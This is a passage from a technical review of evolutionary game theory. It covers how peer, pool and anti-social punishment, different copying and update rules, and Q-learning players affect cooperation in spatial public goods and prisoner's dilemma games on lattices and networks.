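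High fines break the alliance because punishing defectors also fine one another. Where a solid block of them meets a block of plain defectors along a straight border, each punishing defector in the front row loses 3.25f to fines from its own block and 5c from punishing, while the plain defector opposite loses 1.75f. With f = 0.6 and c = 0.05, the total losses are 2.2 for the punishing defector and 1.05 for the plain defector. Punishing defectors can thus do well when scattered but not when packed together, and their losses from clustering grow with the fine. Helbing and colleagues conclude that a very high fine leaves too few punishing defectors to contain the plain defectors. Once the punishing defectors have died out, nobody imposes the fine, so its size no longer matters.

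A higher synergy factor r also weakens the alliance, because cooperators then keep both kinds of defectors scarce. The highest cost at which punishing defectors survive falls as r rises, and reaches zero at about r = 4.7.

### Both kinds of punisher together

If contributors can punish as well, punishing defectors rarely matter. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing and colleagues started each of the four strategies on a quarter of the lattice and ran some simulations for ten million iterations. Punishing defectors usually died out early, leaving the same result as a model without them. These are some of the outcomes:

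| r | Fine | Cost | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Plain cooperators and plain defectors |
| 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Punishing cooperators and a few plain defectors |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Punishing cooperators and plain defectors |
| 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.005 | Punishing cooperators and punishing defectors |
| 2.0, 3.5 or 4.4 | High enough for the cost | Any | Punishing cooperators only |

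In the case where both kinds of punisher survived, plain cooperators had died out by iteration 250, and plain defectors were the most common type. The two kinds of punisher then spread side by side and had eliminated the plain defectors by iteration 12,000. Punishing defectors benefited from the contributions of punishing cooperators and helped them fine plain defectors.

This partnership is even more fragile than the alliance with plain cooperators, because punishing defectors now pay fines to their partners too. They die out if the fine rises much or if punishing becomes more expensive. At high fines, losing them does not harm cooperation, because punishing cooperators can eliminate all defectors without help. The warning against high fines therefore applies when only defectors punish.

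Two strategies can coexist over a range of fines, not just at one exact value, because their clusters change shape. Helbing and colleagues explain that changing the fine alters how many neighbours of each type a border player has, which can rebalance the payoffs on the two sides.

### Defectors who fine contributors

Anti-social punishment removed the benefits of punishment in well-mixed populations when all strategies were equally available. On the lattice, its effect depends on whether cooperators can survive without punishment. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* uses the same fine and cost for both types of punisher, again divided by four. Punishing cooperators fine all defectors, while anti-social punishers are defectors who fine all contributors but never one another.

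At r = 3.8, where cooperators can survive without punishment, anti-social punishers rarely last. With c = 0.4, they die out at every fine, and punishing cooperators eliminate all defectors once the fine exceeds 0.361. With c = 0.02, anti-social punishers replace plain defectors at a fine of 0.284 and coexist with punishing cooperators, but the anti-social punishers die out at somewhat higher fines.

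At r = 3.0, cooperators need punishment to survive. If only punishing cooperators and anti-social punishers are present, the two types impose equal fines on each other along a straight border and lose the same payoff by punishing. The cooperator's lead there is 1.6, the same as without punishment. This lead is too small to sustain cooperation because borders do not stay straight.

Adding plain defectors changes the outcome. With f = 0.8 and c = 0.36, a punishing cooperator facing a plain defector across a straight border earns about 2.4 more, because the defector pays fines and imposes none. Plain defectors do better than anti-social punishers wherever there are contributors to fine. An anti-social punisher on the border pays 1.75c, or 0.63, to punish. A plain defector beside it avoids this cost and is otherwise in the same position, so the anti-social punisher copies it with probability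 0.78 when they compare payoffs. Far from any contributors, anti-social punishers have no one to fine, so the two types earn the same.

A cluster of punishing cooperators can therefore grow behind a thin layer of defectors who don't punish. These defectors displace anti-social punishers at the layer's outer edge, while the cooperators displace the defectors at its inner edge. The layer moves outward until no anti-social punishers remain, and then the cooperators eliminate the defectors too.

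To isolate the effect, Szolnoki and Perc started with two blocks of punishing cooperators in a lattice of anti-social punishers, with f = 0.8 and c = 0.3. The large block had no protection and shrank, while the small one, protected by a thin layer of plain defectors, grew and filled the lattice within 2,000 iterations.

A low cost of punishment is bad for cooperation here. With c = 0.065, a plain defector on the border saves only 0.11 by not punishing, and the anti-social punisher beside it copies it with probability 0.56, barely more than chance. At this cost and a fine of 0.52, all three types persist in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which anti-social punishers displace punishing cooperators, punishing cooperators displace plain defectors, and plain defectors near contributors displace anti-social punishers. Raising the cost for both kinds of punisher helps plain defectors against anti-social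 punishers, but it helps punishing cooperators most, because they then have more plain defectors to displace.

The escape works because plain defectors can free ride on anti-social punishment. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, studied a model in which they are fined for doing so. In groups of nine, contributors can put 1 into a pool that fines defectors, and defectors can put 1 into a pool that fines contributors. Each pool multiplies what it receives by a factor ρ. In the main version, each pool spends half on fining the opposite side and half on fining members of its own side who put nothing into it.

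These second-order fines strongly favour whichever strategy is already common. With ρ = 5, a contributor who saves 1 by not paying, when the other eight contributors all pay, loses 20 in fines. If only one of the nine pays, that player spends 1 and each of the others loses about 0.3. In a well-mixed population with r below 9, plain defectors, anti-social punishers and punishing cooperators can each keep out the others once they dominate. When all strategies start with equal shares and ρ is high enough, punishing cooperators take over if r is also high, and anti-social punishers take over if r is low.

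Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, then put the players on a lattice with eight neighbours each. The copying rule differs from the Fermi rule: all players update at once, and each adopts a strategy from among its neighbours and itself with a probability proportional to the exponential of the payoff. Under this rule, punishers of either kind mostly needed a higher ρ to take over on the lattice than under random mixing. But when punishers did take over, they were contributors at much lower values of r than under random mixing.

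Punishers can also help plain cooperators without surviving themselves. In one run with r = 4 and ρ = 3.47, anti-social punishers spread first, then punishing cooperators displaced them. With most defectors gone, plain cooperators could form blocks, which slowly grew until they dominated the lattice. Defectors returned in narrow bands between the blocks.

### A standing fee

Peer punishers pay nothing in the middle of a cooperative cluster. Pool punishers lack this advantage, because they pay the same fee whether or not there are any defectors.

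In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011), each pool punisher pays c in each of its five groups. A defector pays a fine f in every group that contains at least one pool punisher, and additional punishers don't increase the fine. Neither c nor f is divided by four. Plain cooperators pay no fine and always earn 5c more than pool punishers in the same position, so they displace pool punishers wherever the two meet without defectors.

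However, pool punishers are good at displacing defectors. Along a straight border, a defector has at least one pool punisher in four of its five groups and pays 4f in fines, while the punisher opposite pays 5c in costs. Offsetting an increase of 1 in c therefore requires an increase of 1.25 in f. In the simulations, the phase boundary between defection and pool punishment has the same slope when noise is low.

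The three strategies form another cycle, in which pool punishers displace defectors, defectors displace plain cooperators, and plain cooperators displace pool punishers. The population moves through several states as the fine rises.

| r and cost | Who survives, from the lowest fines to the highest |
|---|---|
| r = 2.0, c = 0.01 | Defectors only; defectors and pool punishers; pool punishers only; all three in a cycle |
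| r = 3.5, c = 0.01 | Defectors only; defectors and pool punishers; all three in a cycle |
| r = 3.8, c = 0.05 | Plain cooperators and defectors; defectors and pool punishers; all three in a cycle |
| r = 3.8, c = 0.1 | Plain cooperators and defectors; defectors and pool punishers; all three in a cycle; plain cooperators and defectors again |

At r = 3.8, cooperation is highest at the upper end of the range of fines in which only defectors and pool punishers survive. Higher fines weaken defectors enough for plain cooperators to survive and displace pool punishers. With c = 0.1, raising the fine further eliminates the punishers, and the population returns to the state it would reach without punishment. The same thing happened with punishing defectors, but because they fined one another.

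In some cycles, the third competitor is a mixture of defectors and pool punishers, which coexist in shared territory and compete as a unit with areas of plain cooperators and areas of plain defectors. At r = 3.5 and c = 0.4, there is also a range of fines just below 1.3 where the cycle's swings grow until one strategy dies out. Pool punishers take over the lattice if plain cooperators disappear first, and defectors take over if pool punishers do.

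Szolnoki and colleagues point out that pool punishers survive on the lattice without fining second-order free riders, whereas in a well-mixed population they would have to fine them. But surviving in a cycle is a weaker result than the outright victories of peer punishers, and even a high fine does not guarantee survival.

Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, instead considers a population-wide fund that fines every defector, even those with no punisher nearby, and charges plain cooperators a fraction of the same fine. If punishers pay a fee of 1 and plain cooperators pay half the defectors' fine, punishers should have the advantage once the full fine exceeds 2. Simulations at r = 4.0 closely matched this threshold, with plain cooperators replacing punishers at a fine of 1.99 and punishers replacing plain cooperators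 at 2.01. The layout of the lattice does not affect the threshold because neither payment depends on who the neighbours are.

Perc also tracked whether the fees covered the cost of the fines. The fees never covered it while plain cooperators remained, but once these cooperators had disappeared, up to half of the population could defect without bankrupting the fund. The model imposes fines even when the fund is in deficit, assuming that loans or lobbying can cover the gap, so the simulations do not show what would happen if an underfunded institution stopped punishing.

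### Pool punishers against peer punishers

Peer punishers contribute and fine defectors, but they are second-order free riders on a punishment pool because they don't pay its standing fee. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, put peer and pool punishers on the same lattice with plain cooperators and defectors. They compared a "hard" version, in which each peer punisher pays c to fine each defector f, with a "weak" version that divides both amounts by four.

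In the hard version, pool punishers died out at all three synergy factors tested (2.0, 3.5 and 3.8). Peer punishers won if their fines were high enough, but heavy punishment could also work against them. With r = 2.0 and c = 0.8, the outcome depended on the fine as follows:

- Below 0.997, defectors displaced peer punishers directly.
- Between 0.997 and 1.48, peer punishers would have beaten defectors on their own, but defectors won when plain cooperators were present.
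- Between 1.48 and 2.10, defectors, plain cooperators and peer punishers coexisted.
- Above 2.10, only peer punishers remained.

The second of these ranges is surprising. With a fine of 1.2, a peer punisher on a straight border earns −3.4 and the defector opposite earns −5.6, but a plain cooperator in the punisher's place would earn 2.2. Plain cooperators therefore spread along the border in a layer one player thick, then drift into the punishers' territory, where they earn the same as punishers. Defectors can then break through wherever too few punishers are left near the border. Once the punishers are gone, the defectors eliminate the plain cooperators too. A similar layer helped punishers in the mixed clusters of Flores and colleagues, but only when r was about 3 or more.

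In the weak version, pool punishers can survive if their fee, c, is very low. At r = 3.8, they have no effect on the outcome if c is above 0.0253. With c = 0.005, they displace both plain cooperators and peer punishers over a range of fines, even though they pay more than either. As in the contest between peer punishers and plain cooperators, each type occupies separate islands among defectors, and the type that does best against defectors wins. At higher fines the islands merge, so pool and peer punishers meet directly, and peer punishers gain because they don't pay the fee.

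At r = 2.0, the two kinds of punishment can cancel each other out. With c = 0.1, everyone eventually defects over a range of fines ending at 0.978, even though pool punishers could take over from defectors if no other types were present. The table applies the payoff rules to a fine of 0.97.

| Type of contributor | Cost of punishing far from defectors | Lead over the defector across a straight border | Lead over a defector who has advanced one site |
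|---|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | 0.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Peer punisher | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Plain cooperator | 0 | −0.6 | −3.8 |

Pool punishers do best against defectors, but inside their own territory they earn 0.5 less than a peer punisher or a plain cooperator would. A pool punisher who compares payoffs with a peer punisher there switches to peer punishment with probability 0.73. A single peer punisher or plain cooperator can therefore start a takeover of the whole territory. The new occupants cannot hold it against defectors at this fine, so the defectors take over. At fines above 0.978, peer punishers can beat defectors without pool punishers, and they win.

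At lower fines and costs, the same weakness can lead to a stable cycle instead. With f = 0.7 and c = 0.025, pool punishers displace defectors, peer punishers displace pool punishers, and defectors displace peer punishers. Plain cooperators hold the peer punishers' place in the cycle that forms without peer punishers. When Szolnoki and colleagues let the two cycles compete on one lattice, the cycle with peer punishers won.

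Such results can require very large populations. With r = 2.0, f = 0.78 and c = 0.1 in the weak version, a cycle of defectors, plain cooperators and pool punishers can displace any other outcome once it has formed. Yet most runs from a random start on a lattice of 25 million players ended with only defectors or only pool punishers, because at least one strategy died out before the cycle could form. Szolnoki and colleagues therefore let each possible outcome develop in its own part of the lattice before removing the barriers between them. This method identifies which outcome would prevail in an unlimited population, but a real population, even one the size of a country, could settle on a different outcome.

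## How the details of copying change the outcome on a lattice

Most of the lattice simulations so far use the Fermi rule, in which a player compares payoffs with one random neighbour. Other copying rules can reverse the outcome even when the players, payoffs and lattice stay the same. The outcome depends largely on who competes with whom for a site, because that determines whether a player can gain by harming its neighbours.

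### Harming a neighbour to take its place

Biological models treat copying as death followed by replacement. Under fertility updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, with higher earners more likely to succeed. Under viability updating, players with low payoffs are more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills the site regardless of its own payoff. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment*, suggest a human reading of viability updating in which someone who does badly decides to change behaviour, then copies a person chosen at random.

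Viability updating can favour spite, which here means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower someone else's. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of dying in some round, but a fine raises a defector's chance to 20% and imposing it raises the punisher's to 11%. If the defector dies, its four neighbours, including the punisher, are equally likely to take over the site. The fine therefore raises the punisher's chance of gaining a site by 2.5 percentage points and its chance of losing its own by only 1, so punishing is worthwhile even if no defector changes its behaviour in response.

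Under fertility updating, a fine weakens the defector in contests for other sites but does not empty the defector's own site any sooner. On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, two adjacent players have no neighbour in common, so the punisher never competes in those contests against the defector it fined. The fine helps the defector's rivals, who may or may not be punishers themselves.

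Mayuko Nakamaru and Yoh Iwasa compared viability and fertility updating in papers of 2005 and 2006. According to Shimao and Nakamaru's summary, punishment and cooperation can evolve together under viability updating both in a well-mixed population and on a lattice, but under fertility updating only on a lattice. Nakamaru adds in *The coevolution of altruism and punishment* that defectors who punish other defectors help cooperators evolve in a well-mixed population under viability updating, but not under fertility updating. On the lattice, these punishing defectors help punishing cooperators spread under both rules, while cooperators who don't punish hold them back. In the Fermi-rule simulations of Helbing and colleagues, punishing defectors rarely mattered once contributors could punish too.

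Sekiguchi and Nakamaru (2008), in *空間構造と空白サイトを考慮した進化ゲーム* (roughly, "evolutionary games with spatial structure and empty sites"), report that on a full lattice, the success of punishing cooperators depends only on the size of the fine under viability updating, but also on the benefit of cooperation under fertility updating.

Letting sites stay empty after a death makes the benefit matter under viability updating too. Punishing cooperators in a cluster raise one another's payoffs and seldom die, so their clusters have few gaps, while clusters of defectors have many. When the benefit is high, punishing cooperators can therefore win with fines that would be too low on a full lattice. Under fertility updating, gaps hurt cooperation when the benefit is low and some contributors do not punish. Punishers cannot fine an empty site, and the other contributors do not fine anyone, so defectors lose less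 than on a full lattice.

### A correction for having neighbours

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, worked out how much different copying rules reward helping and harming. They consider very large networks in which every player has k neighbours and payoffs have only a slight influence on who copies whom. The replicator equation for well-mixed populations still works on such a network if one adds a correction to each payoff. The correction depends on the rule:

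- Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the site. This is fertility updating.
- Under imitation updating, a random player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour. Its own payoff competes with those of its neighbours.
- Under birth-death updating, players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent.

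The Fermi rule, despite being a form of imitation, behaves like birth-death updating in this setting.

For a punishing cooperator facing a defector, the correction is

[(payoff between two punishers − payoff between two defectors) + w × (punisher's payoff against a defector − defector's payoff against a punisher)] / (k − 2)

The weight w is 1/(k + 1) for death-birth, 3/(k + 3) for imitation and 1 for birth-death updating. The first difference measures the advantage of clustering, since neighbours tend to use the same strategy. In a network with k = 4, a third of a punisher's neighbours are punishers even when punishers are very rare. The second difference, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call spite, measures what a player gains relative to a neighbour with the other strategy.

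In a two-player game, for example, a contributor pays 1 to give the other player 3, and a punisher pays c = 0.3 to fine a defector f = 1. Two punishers earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher earns −1.3 and the defector earns 2, so the second difference is −3.3. The contribution accounts for −4 of this, because it costs the punisher 1 and gives the defector 3, and f − c adds 0.7. With four neighbours, the corrections are as follows.

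| Part of the correction | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Contributing to a defector | −0.40 | −0.86 | −2.00 |
| Fining a defector (f − c) | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Total | +0.67 | +0.29 | −0.65 |

Clustering brings the same benefit under all three rules. Helping a defector counts against a punisher five times as much under birth-death updating as under death-birth updating, but harming one also counts in the punisher's favour five times as much. When the fine is modest, the help a punisher gives a defector outweighs the harm it does, so birth-death updating is the worst of the three rules for punishers. When the fine is above 4.3, birth-death updating is the best, because a punisher then does better than the defector it meets.

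Adding the corrections to the payoffs gives these thresholds for the same game.

| | Well-mixed | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of punishers above which they spread against defectors, with a fine of 1 | None | 48% | 77% | None |
| Fine above which rare punishers spread against defectors | None | 7.3 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Fine above which punishers gain on plain cooperators while defectors are present | None | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

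The last row concerns second-order free riding. On the network, a punisher gains from harming defectors. Under birth-death updating, this gain exceeds the cost of punishing when the fine is more than three times c, so plain cooperators lose their advantage over punishers. At a fine of 1, however, defectors still beat both cooperators and punishers.

Ohtsuki and Nowak find that, without punishment, cooperators beat defectors if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds k under death-birth updating or k + 2 under imitation, but never under birth-death updating. With k = 4 and a ratio of 3, plain cooperators would therefore fail under all three rules, but the punishers in the example succeed under death-birth updating.

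The corrections also help explain why the benefit made no difference in Nakamaru and Iwasa's viability model. Under birth-death updating, a higher benefit adds as much to the clustering part as it subtracts through contributions to defectors. If punishers and defectors start in equal numbers, punishers spread when the fine f exceeds 2 + c (2.3 here), whatever the benefit. Under death-birth updating, the fine they need falls from 1.63 at a benefit of 2 to 0.97 at a benefit of 3.

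*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that, when payoffs have little influence, viability updating (which is not in the table) favours one strategy over another under the same condition as birth-death updating. The condition is the same as in a well-mixed population, and the result holds on a class of networks that includes the square lattice. The paper also considers a rule in which a random player reproduces and its offspring is most likely to displace a neighbour with a low payoff. Although payoffs affect death under this rule, it has the same condition as death-birth updating. The condition depends on whether payoffs affect the first step, in which the whole population competes, or the second, in which only neighbours do.

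These formulas explain why copying rules differ better than they predict what will happen on a particular lattice. They leave out the short loops that connect a player's neighbours on a square grid, and they assume weak selection. In the simulations that Helbing and colleagues build on, where payoffs have a strong influence and groups overlap, plain cooperators survive among defectors without punishment, even though the formulas predict that they can never beat defectors under the Fermi rule.

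### When spite works for defectors too

An update rule that rewards harming others rewards defectors who do so as well as contributors. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment* (Armao, 2009) presents joint work with David Rand, Mayuko Nakamaru and Hisashi Ohtsuki on a two-player game in which defectors can fine cooperators. In infinite populations, evolution no longer favours cooperation once this anti-social punishment is possible, under either the replicator equation or a viability rule. In a further study the four published in 2010, anti-social punishment stops cooperators from invading under viability updating.

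In the worked example, suppose that all the defectors fine contributors on the same terms as punishing cooperators fine defectors. When a punishing cooperator meets a defector, each loses 0.3 by fining the other and 1 by being fined, so the fines cancel out of the correction. The correction falls to 0.6 under death-birth updating, 0.14 under imitation and −1 under birth-death updating, the same as for plain cooperators facing plain defectors. But a rare punishing cooperator still loses payoff to fines from the defectors around it. Raising the fine now makes invasion harder, and no fine is high enough to let punishing cooperators invade.

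In the lattice simulations of *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, plain defectors restored cooperation by displacing the anti-social punishers. This may not happen under an update rule that strongly rewards spite. By the same calculation as for contributors, anti-social punishers gain on plain defectors under birth-death updating if the fine is more than three times the cost of punishing. In the successful run described earlier, the fine was 2.2 times the cost. When it was eight times the cost, anti-social punishers persisted in a cycle with the other types. The comparison with the calculation is only rough, since those simulations used a public goods game and strong selection.

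### Strict or graduated fines

Shimao and Nakamaru studied players who also differ in how much they contribute and how harshly they judge others, using viability updating on a 50 by 50 lattice. Each player has a contribution level between 0 and 1, a severity of punishment, a threshold below which it considers others' contributions too low, and a strictness, which sets how sharply the fine drops at that threshold. A very strict punisher fines everyone well below the threshold almost equally and hardly fines anyone above it, while a graduated punisher reduces the fine gradually as contributions rise.

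Groups have four members, r is 3, and a fine costs its target ten times what it costs the punisher. All players start without contributing or punishing, and small mutations change their traits over a million generations. If nobody can punish, the average contribution ends up at about 0.06 on the lattice and 0.04 when players meet at random. Punishment raises it much higher in both cases. Strict punishment produces more cooperation than graduated punishment on the lattice, but less under random matching. Contributions stay low if punishers fine everyone about equally, regardless of what they contribute.

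Shimao and Nakamaru also replaced some of each player's neighbours with random opponents. As the share of random opponents grew, cooperation fell under strict punishment but rose under graduated punishment.

The success of punishment under random matching seems to contradict a result in *Runaway selection for cooperation and strict-and-severe punishment*, where Nakamaru and Dieckmann (2011) prove that costly cooperation and punishment never evolve together in their well-mixed population. In their model, contributions received from others raise a player's birth rate, while fines and the costs of contributing and punishing raise its death rate, so the model does not use pure viability updating. Under random mixing, severity affects a punisher's own success only through its cost, so selection removes severity.

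Shimao and Nakamaru's random matching does not fully mix the players. In each turn, they place eight random opponents around one player, and if that player dies, one of those eight fills its site. A punisher who helps kill an opponent therefore has a one in eight chance of taking its place. If anyone in a large population could fill the site, the chance would be close to zero.

On the lattice, Nakamaru and Dieckmann also find that stricter punishment works better, and that strictness evolves when it can vary. Neighbours sustain a little cooperation even without fines. Mild punishment then spreads because it puts low contributors at a disadvantage, which favours larger contributions and higher thresholds. Eventually, players punish those who give slightly less than average. This happens only if costs do not rise too steeply with the amount contributed or the severity of punishment.

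The gradual start avoids the obstacle that rare punishers face when players can only contribute and punish each fully or not at all, because a mutant that gives and punishes slightly more than its neighbours loses little payoff. However, neither model lets players fine high contributors more than low ones, so neither tests whether anti-social punishment could evolve gradually too.

### Playing with neighbours and copying strangers

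On a lattice, players normally interact with the same neighbours they copy. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects*, separate whom players share a pot with, whom they punish and whom they copy. Each can be local, global or something in between. The 100 players sit in a ring, and a local group is a player and the two nearest players on each side. A player copies another only if the other earns more, and 1% of choices are random.

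| Game | Punishment | Copying | Outcome after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Local | Global | The most robust cooperation |
| Local | Local | Local | Cooperation, but defectors spread more easily |
| Local | Global | Local | Cooperation, with about 8% defectors |
| Global | Local | Local | Cooperation, though groups of defectors grow larger before they disappear |
| Global | Global | Global | Defectors take over, mostly within 30 generations |

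In the ring, copying players who are not neighbors makes cooperation more secure, as long as individuals play the game only with their neighbors. This result, shown in the first row, is some evidence against the view that cooperation on a lattice needs local copying to form clusters.

The payoffs partly explain this. With r = 2 and groups of five, a contributor surrounded by contributors earns 1, and a defector surrounded by defectors earns 0. If that defector can copy only its neighbours, it has nobody better off to copy. If it can copy anyone in a mostly cooperative population, it will probably compare itself with a contributor who earns more. Defectors inside a block can therefore switch to contributing under global copying, whereas under local copying only those at the edges can.

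Punishers are still needed at those edges. Where a block of cooperators who don't punish meets a block of defectors, the cooperator at the edge earns 0.2 and the defector next to it earns 0.8. If the cooperators do punish, each defector loses 1.5 for every punisher among its four neighbours, and each punisher loses 0.75 for every neighbouring defector. The cooperator at the edge then earns −1.3 and the defector next to it earns −2.2.

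Global copying threatens cooperation when the game is less local or defectors are common. The last contributor in the example earns more than the defector next to it, but less than the 0 earned by a defector far from any punisher. If the game is fully global, everyone receives almost the same amount from others' contributions, and a defector with no punishers nearby earns at least 0.6 more than any contributor. Local copying then protects cooperation because players compare themselves with defectors whom their neighbours have just fined. Okada and colleagues find that cooperation in a global game requires both local punishment and local copying.

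Okada and colleagues' result narrows the claim that copying must be local, but does not refute it. A fine of 1.5 from a single neighbour is more than double the 0.6 that a player saves by defecting, so contributors depend much less on clustering for protection than they do in Helbing and colleagues' simulations with modest fines. Plain cooperators and punishers also still occupy alternating stretches of the ring when the runs end, and 100 generations are too few to tell whether drift would eventually eliminate the punishers. Okada and colleagues warn that the results may depend on the network, and that heavy fines might sustain cooperation with only the few punishers that arise through random choice.

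### Two copying rules that mostly agree

Some changes to the copying rule make less difference. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (Pereda and Muller, 2026) compares the Fermi rule with a replicator rule in a model of social pressure. Players are linked in random networks of 1,000 instead of a lattice, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its direct contacts. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator earns up to b, the temptation to defect, which ranges from 1 to 2. All other payoffs are 0.

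Some cooperators are vigilant. A defector gains less by exploiting a cooperator who has vigilant contacts, and earns only 1 if all of that cooperator's contacts are vigilant. A cooperator becomes vigilant when a large enough share of its own contacts were vigilant in the previous round. Vigilance works somewhat like punishment, but it lowers only the defector's payoff. Cooperators therefore have no cost to avoid, so the model has no second-order free riders in the usual sense.

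Pereda and Muller ran both rules on four kinds of network, varying the temptation and the share of vigilant contacts needed. The two rules gave the same overall pattern, with defection replacing cooperation as the temptation grew. The share of cooperators differed between the rules by an average of 0.07 to 0.13, depending on the network.

The two rules differ much more than average near the point where cooperation collapses. In one densely connected network, cooperation drops from nearly complete to almost none as b, the temptation to defect, rises from 1.0 to about 1.2. The drop occurs at slightly different values of b under the two rules, and between those values the share of cooperators differs by as much as 0.86. At high values of b, where both rules lead to defection, it differs by less than 0.03.

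The two rules are similar, which makes the agreement less surprising. In both, a player compares itself with a contact and is more likely to switch the further it is behind. Neither rule includes the competition among neighbours for a player's site that distinguishes death-birth from birth-death updating.

Changing who watches whom had a larger effect than changing the rule. In a sparse random network, cooperation collapsed at a temptation of about 1.3 when only direct contacts could exert pressure, and at about 1.7 when contacts of contacts could too. But most of the benefit of longer reach disappeared when the network of who watched whom was unrelated to the network of who played whom. In one comparison, with pressure reaching four steps, about 73% of players cooperated when the two networks matched and almost none did when they didn't. Pereda and Muller used only the Fermi rule for these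 longer ranges, so the close agreement between the rules was shown only for pressure from direct contacts.

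## Reinforcement learning and mixed update rules on the lattice

Fixed neighbours help imitators cooperate. They make little difference to best responders but can matter a great deal to players who learn from experience.

### Best responders with fixed neighbours

In the public goods game on a lattice, contributing at r = 3.8 lowers a player's total payoff across its five groups by 1.2, whatever its neighbours do. Best responders therefore all defect, although imitators with the same payoffs sustain a mix of cooperators and defectors.

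In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) tested best response in two-player games on lattices, random networks, small-world networks and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many links. When half of the players started as cooperators, the outcome on every network was almost the same as in a well-mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone defected. Roca and colleagues suspect that people making economic decisions are closer to best responders than to imitators. If so, results about imitation on networks may not apply to them.

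Roca and colleagues did find an effect in coordination games, where each player does best by doing what most others do. Punishment creates such a game if players must either defect or both contribute and punish. In the earlier two-player game, a contributor pays 1 to give the other player 3, and a fine costs the punisher 0.3. If the fine is raised to 2.5, punishers earn more than defectors when they make up more than 46% of the population. In a well-mixed population that starts with one-third punishers, best responders therefore all end up defecting. On a lattice with four neighbours, their results imply that punishers win from the same start.

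The difference comes from the edges of clusters. A random start leaves some patches with more punishers than average. Where the edge of such a patch has a step in it, the defector in the corner has two punishing and two defecting neighbours. If punishing does better against that even split, the defector switches, the step moves one site, and the next defector faces the same choice. So unless the starting shares are very lopsided, the strategy that does better against two neighbours of each kind wins. This can also work against punishers: if they needed 55% of the population to do better than defectors, they would lose on the lattice even if they started with two-thirds.

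Players have this advantage only if they cannot contribute without punishing. If they can, best responders stop punishing, as they do in a well-mixed population.

Best response can also produce patterns very different from the clusters that imitators form. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by doing the opposite of the other player, so neighbours tend to differ and the lattice looks like a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors. Two cooperators share a cost of 2 to produce a benefit b for both, while a cooperator who meets a defector pays the whole cost. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, adds a third option, in which a player secures the benefit for itself at a cost between 1 and 2.

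With four neighbours, cooperation survives if the benefit b is above about 2.33 and the private solution costs more than 1.75. With eight neighbours, these thresholds are about 2.14 and 1.88. With fewer neighbours, cooperation can thus survive a cheaper private solution but needs a larger benefit. Takesue contrasts this with imitation, under which networks expand the range of payoffs that allow cooperators to persist in this game.

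### Q-learners and imitators without punishment

Q-learning is the standard form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in this literature. Two studies compare it with the Fermi rule in the public goods game on a lattice, and their results differ on which rule produces more cooperation.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, used a lattice of 100 by 100 sites. Each Q-learner knows whether most of its four neighbours cooperated, most defected, or the two were tied. Some Q-learners keep contributing once r exceeds 3.29, compared with a threshold of 4.59 for players using the Fermi rule. Imitators who cooperate form clusters, while cooperating Q-learners are scattered evenly across the lattice.

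At r = 3.3, a player surrounded by four defectors loses 0.34 by contributing. If one neighbour contributes, the player earns 0.32 by contributing and 0.66 by defecting, but defecting tends to return the neighbourhood to complete defection, where everyone earns 0. According to Zheng and colleagues, Q-learners who value the future try to avoid that outcome, so they sometimes contribute even when most of their neighbours defect. They need a low learning rate and a high discount factor to do so. Players who forget quickly or care little about later rounds stop contributing.

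Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, found the opposite ranking. At r = 4.4, about 76% of imitators cooperated, compared with slightly under half of Q-learners. Imitators began to cooperate at r = 3.7 and all cooperated from r = 5.1. Some Q-learners cooperated even at low values of r, but the share who did never exceeded 60%.

The studies may disagree partly because their players learn from different payoffs. The Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues learn only from the group centred on themselves, whereas players in the 2025 study add up their payoffs from all five groups. The later study also started with cooperators on one half of the lattice and defectors on the other, which gave imitators a large cluster of cooperators from the start.

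It is also odd that the 60% ceiling held even at r = 6, where contributing raises a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the others do. A player who fails to contribute there has learned badly, so the result is weak evidence about how Q-learners respond to a social dilemma. Neither study supports a general claim that one rule is better for cooperation.

### Cooperators who punish one time in five

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies Q-learners that can punish, on a lattice of the same size. Each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and when only one player defects, the defector earns 1.1 and the cooperator −0.1. Cooperating with a neighbour therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.1 and raises the neighbour's by 1.1.

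In each round, every cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing. If it does, it fines all its defecting neighbours and pays a cost for each. A player's state is the number of cooperators, from zero to five, among itself and its four neighbours. For each state, the player keeps one value for cooperating and another for defecting. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 1%.

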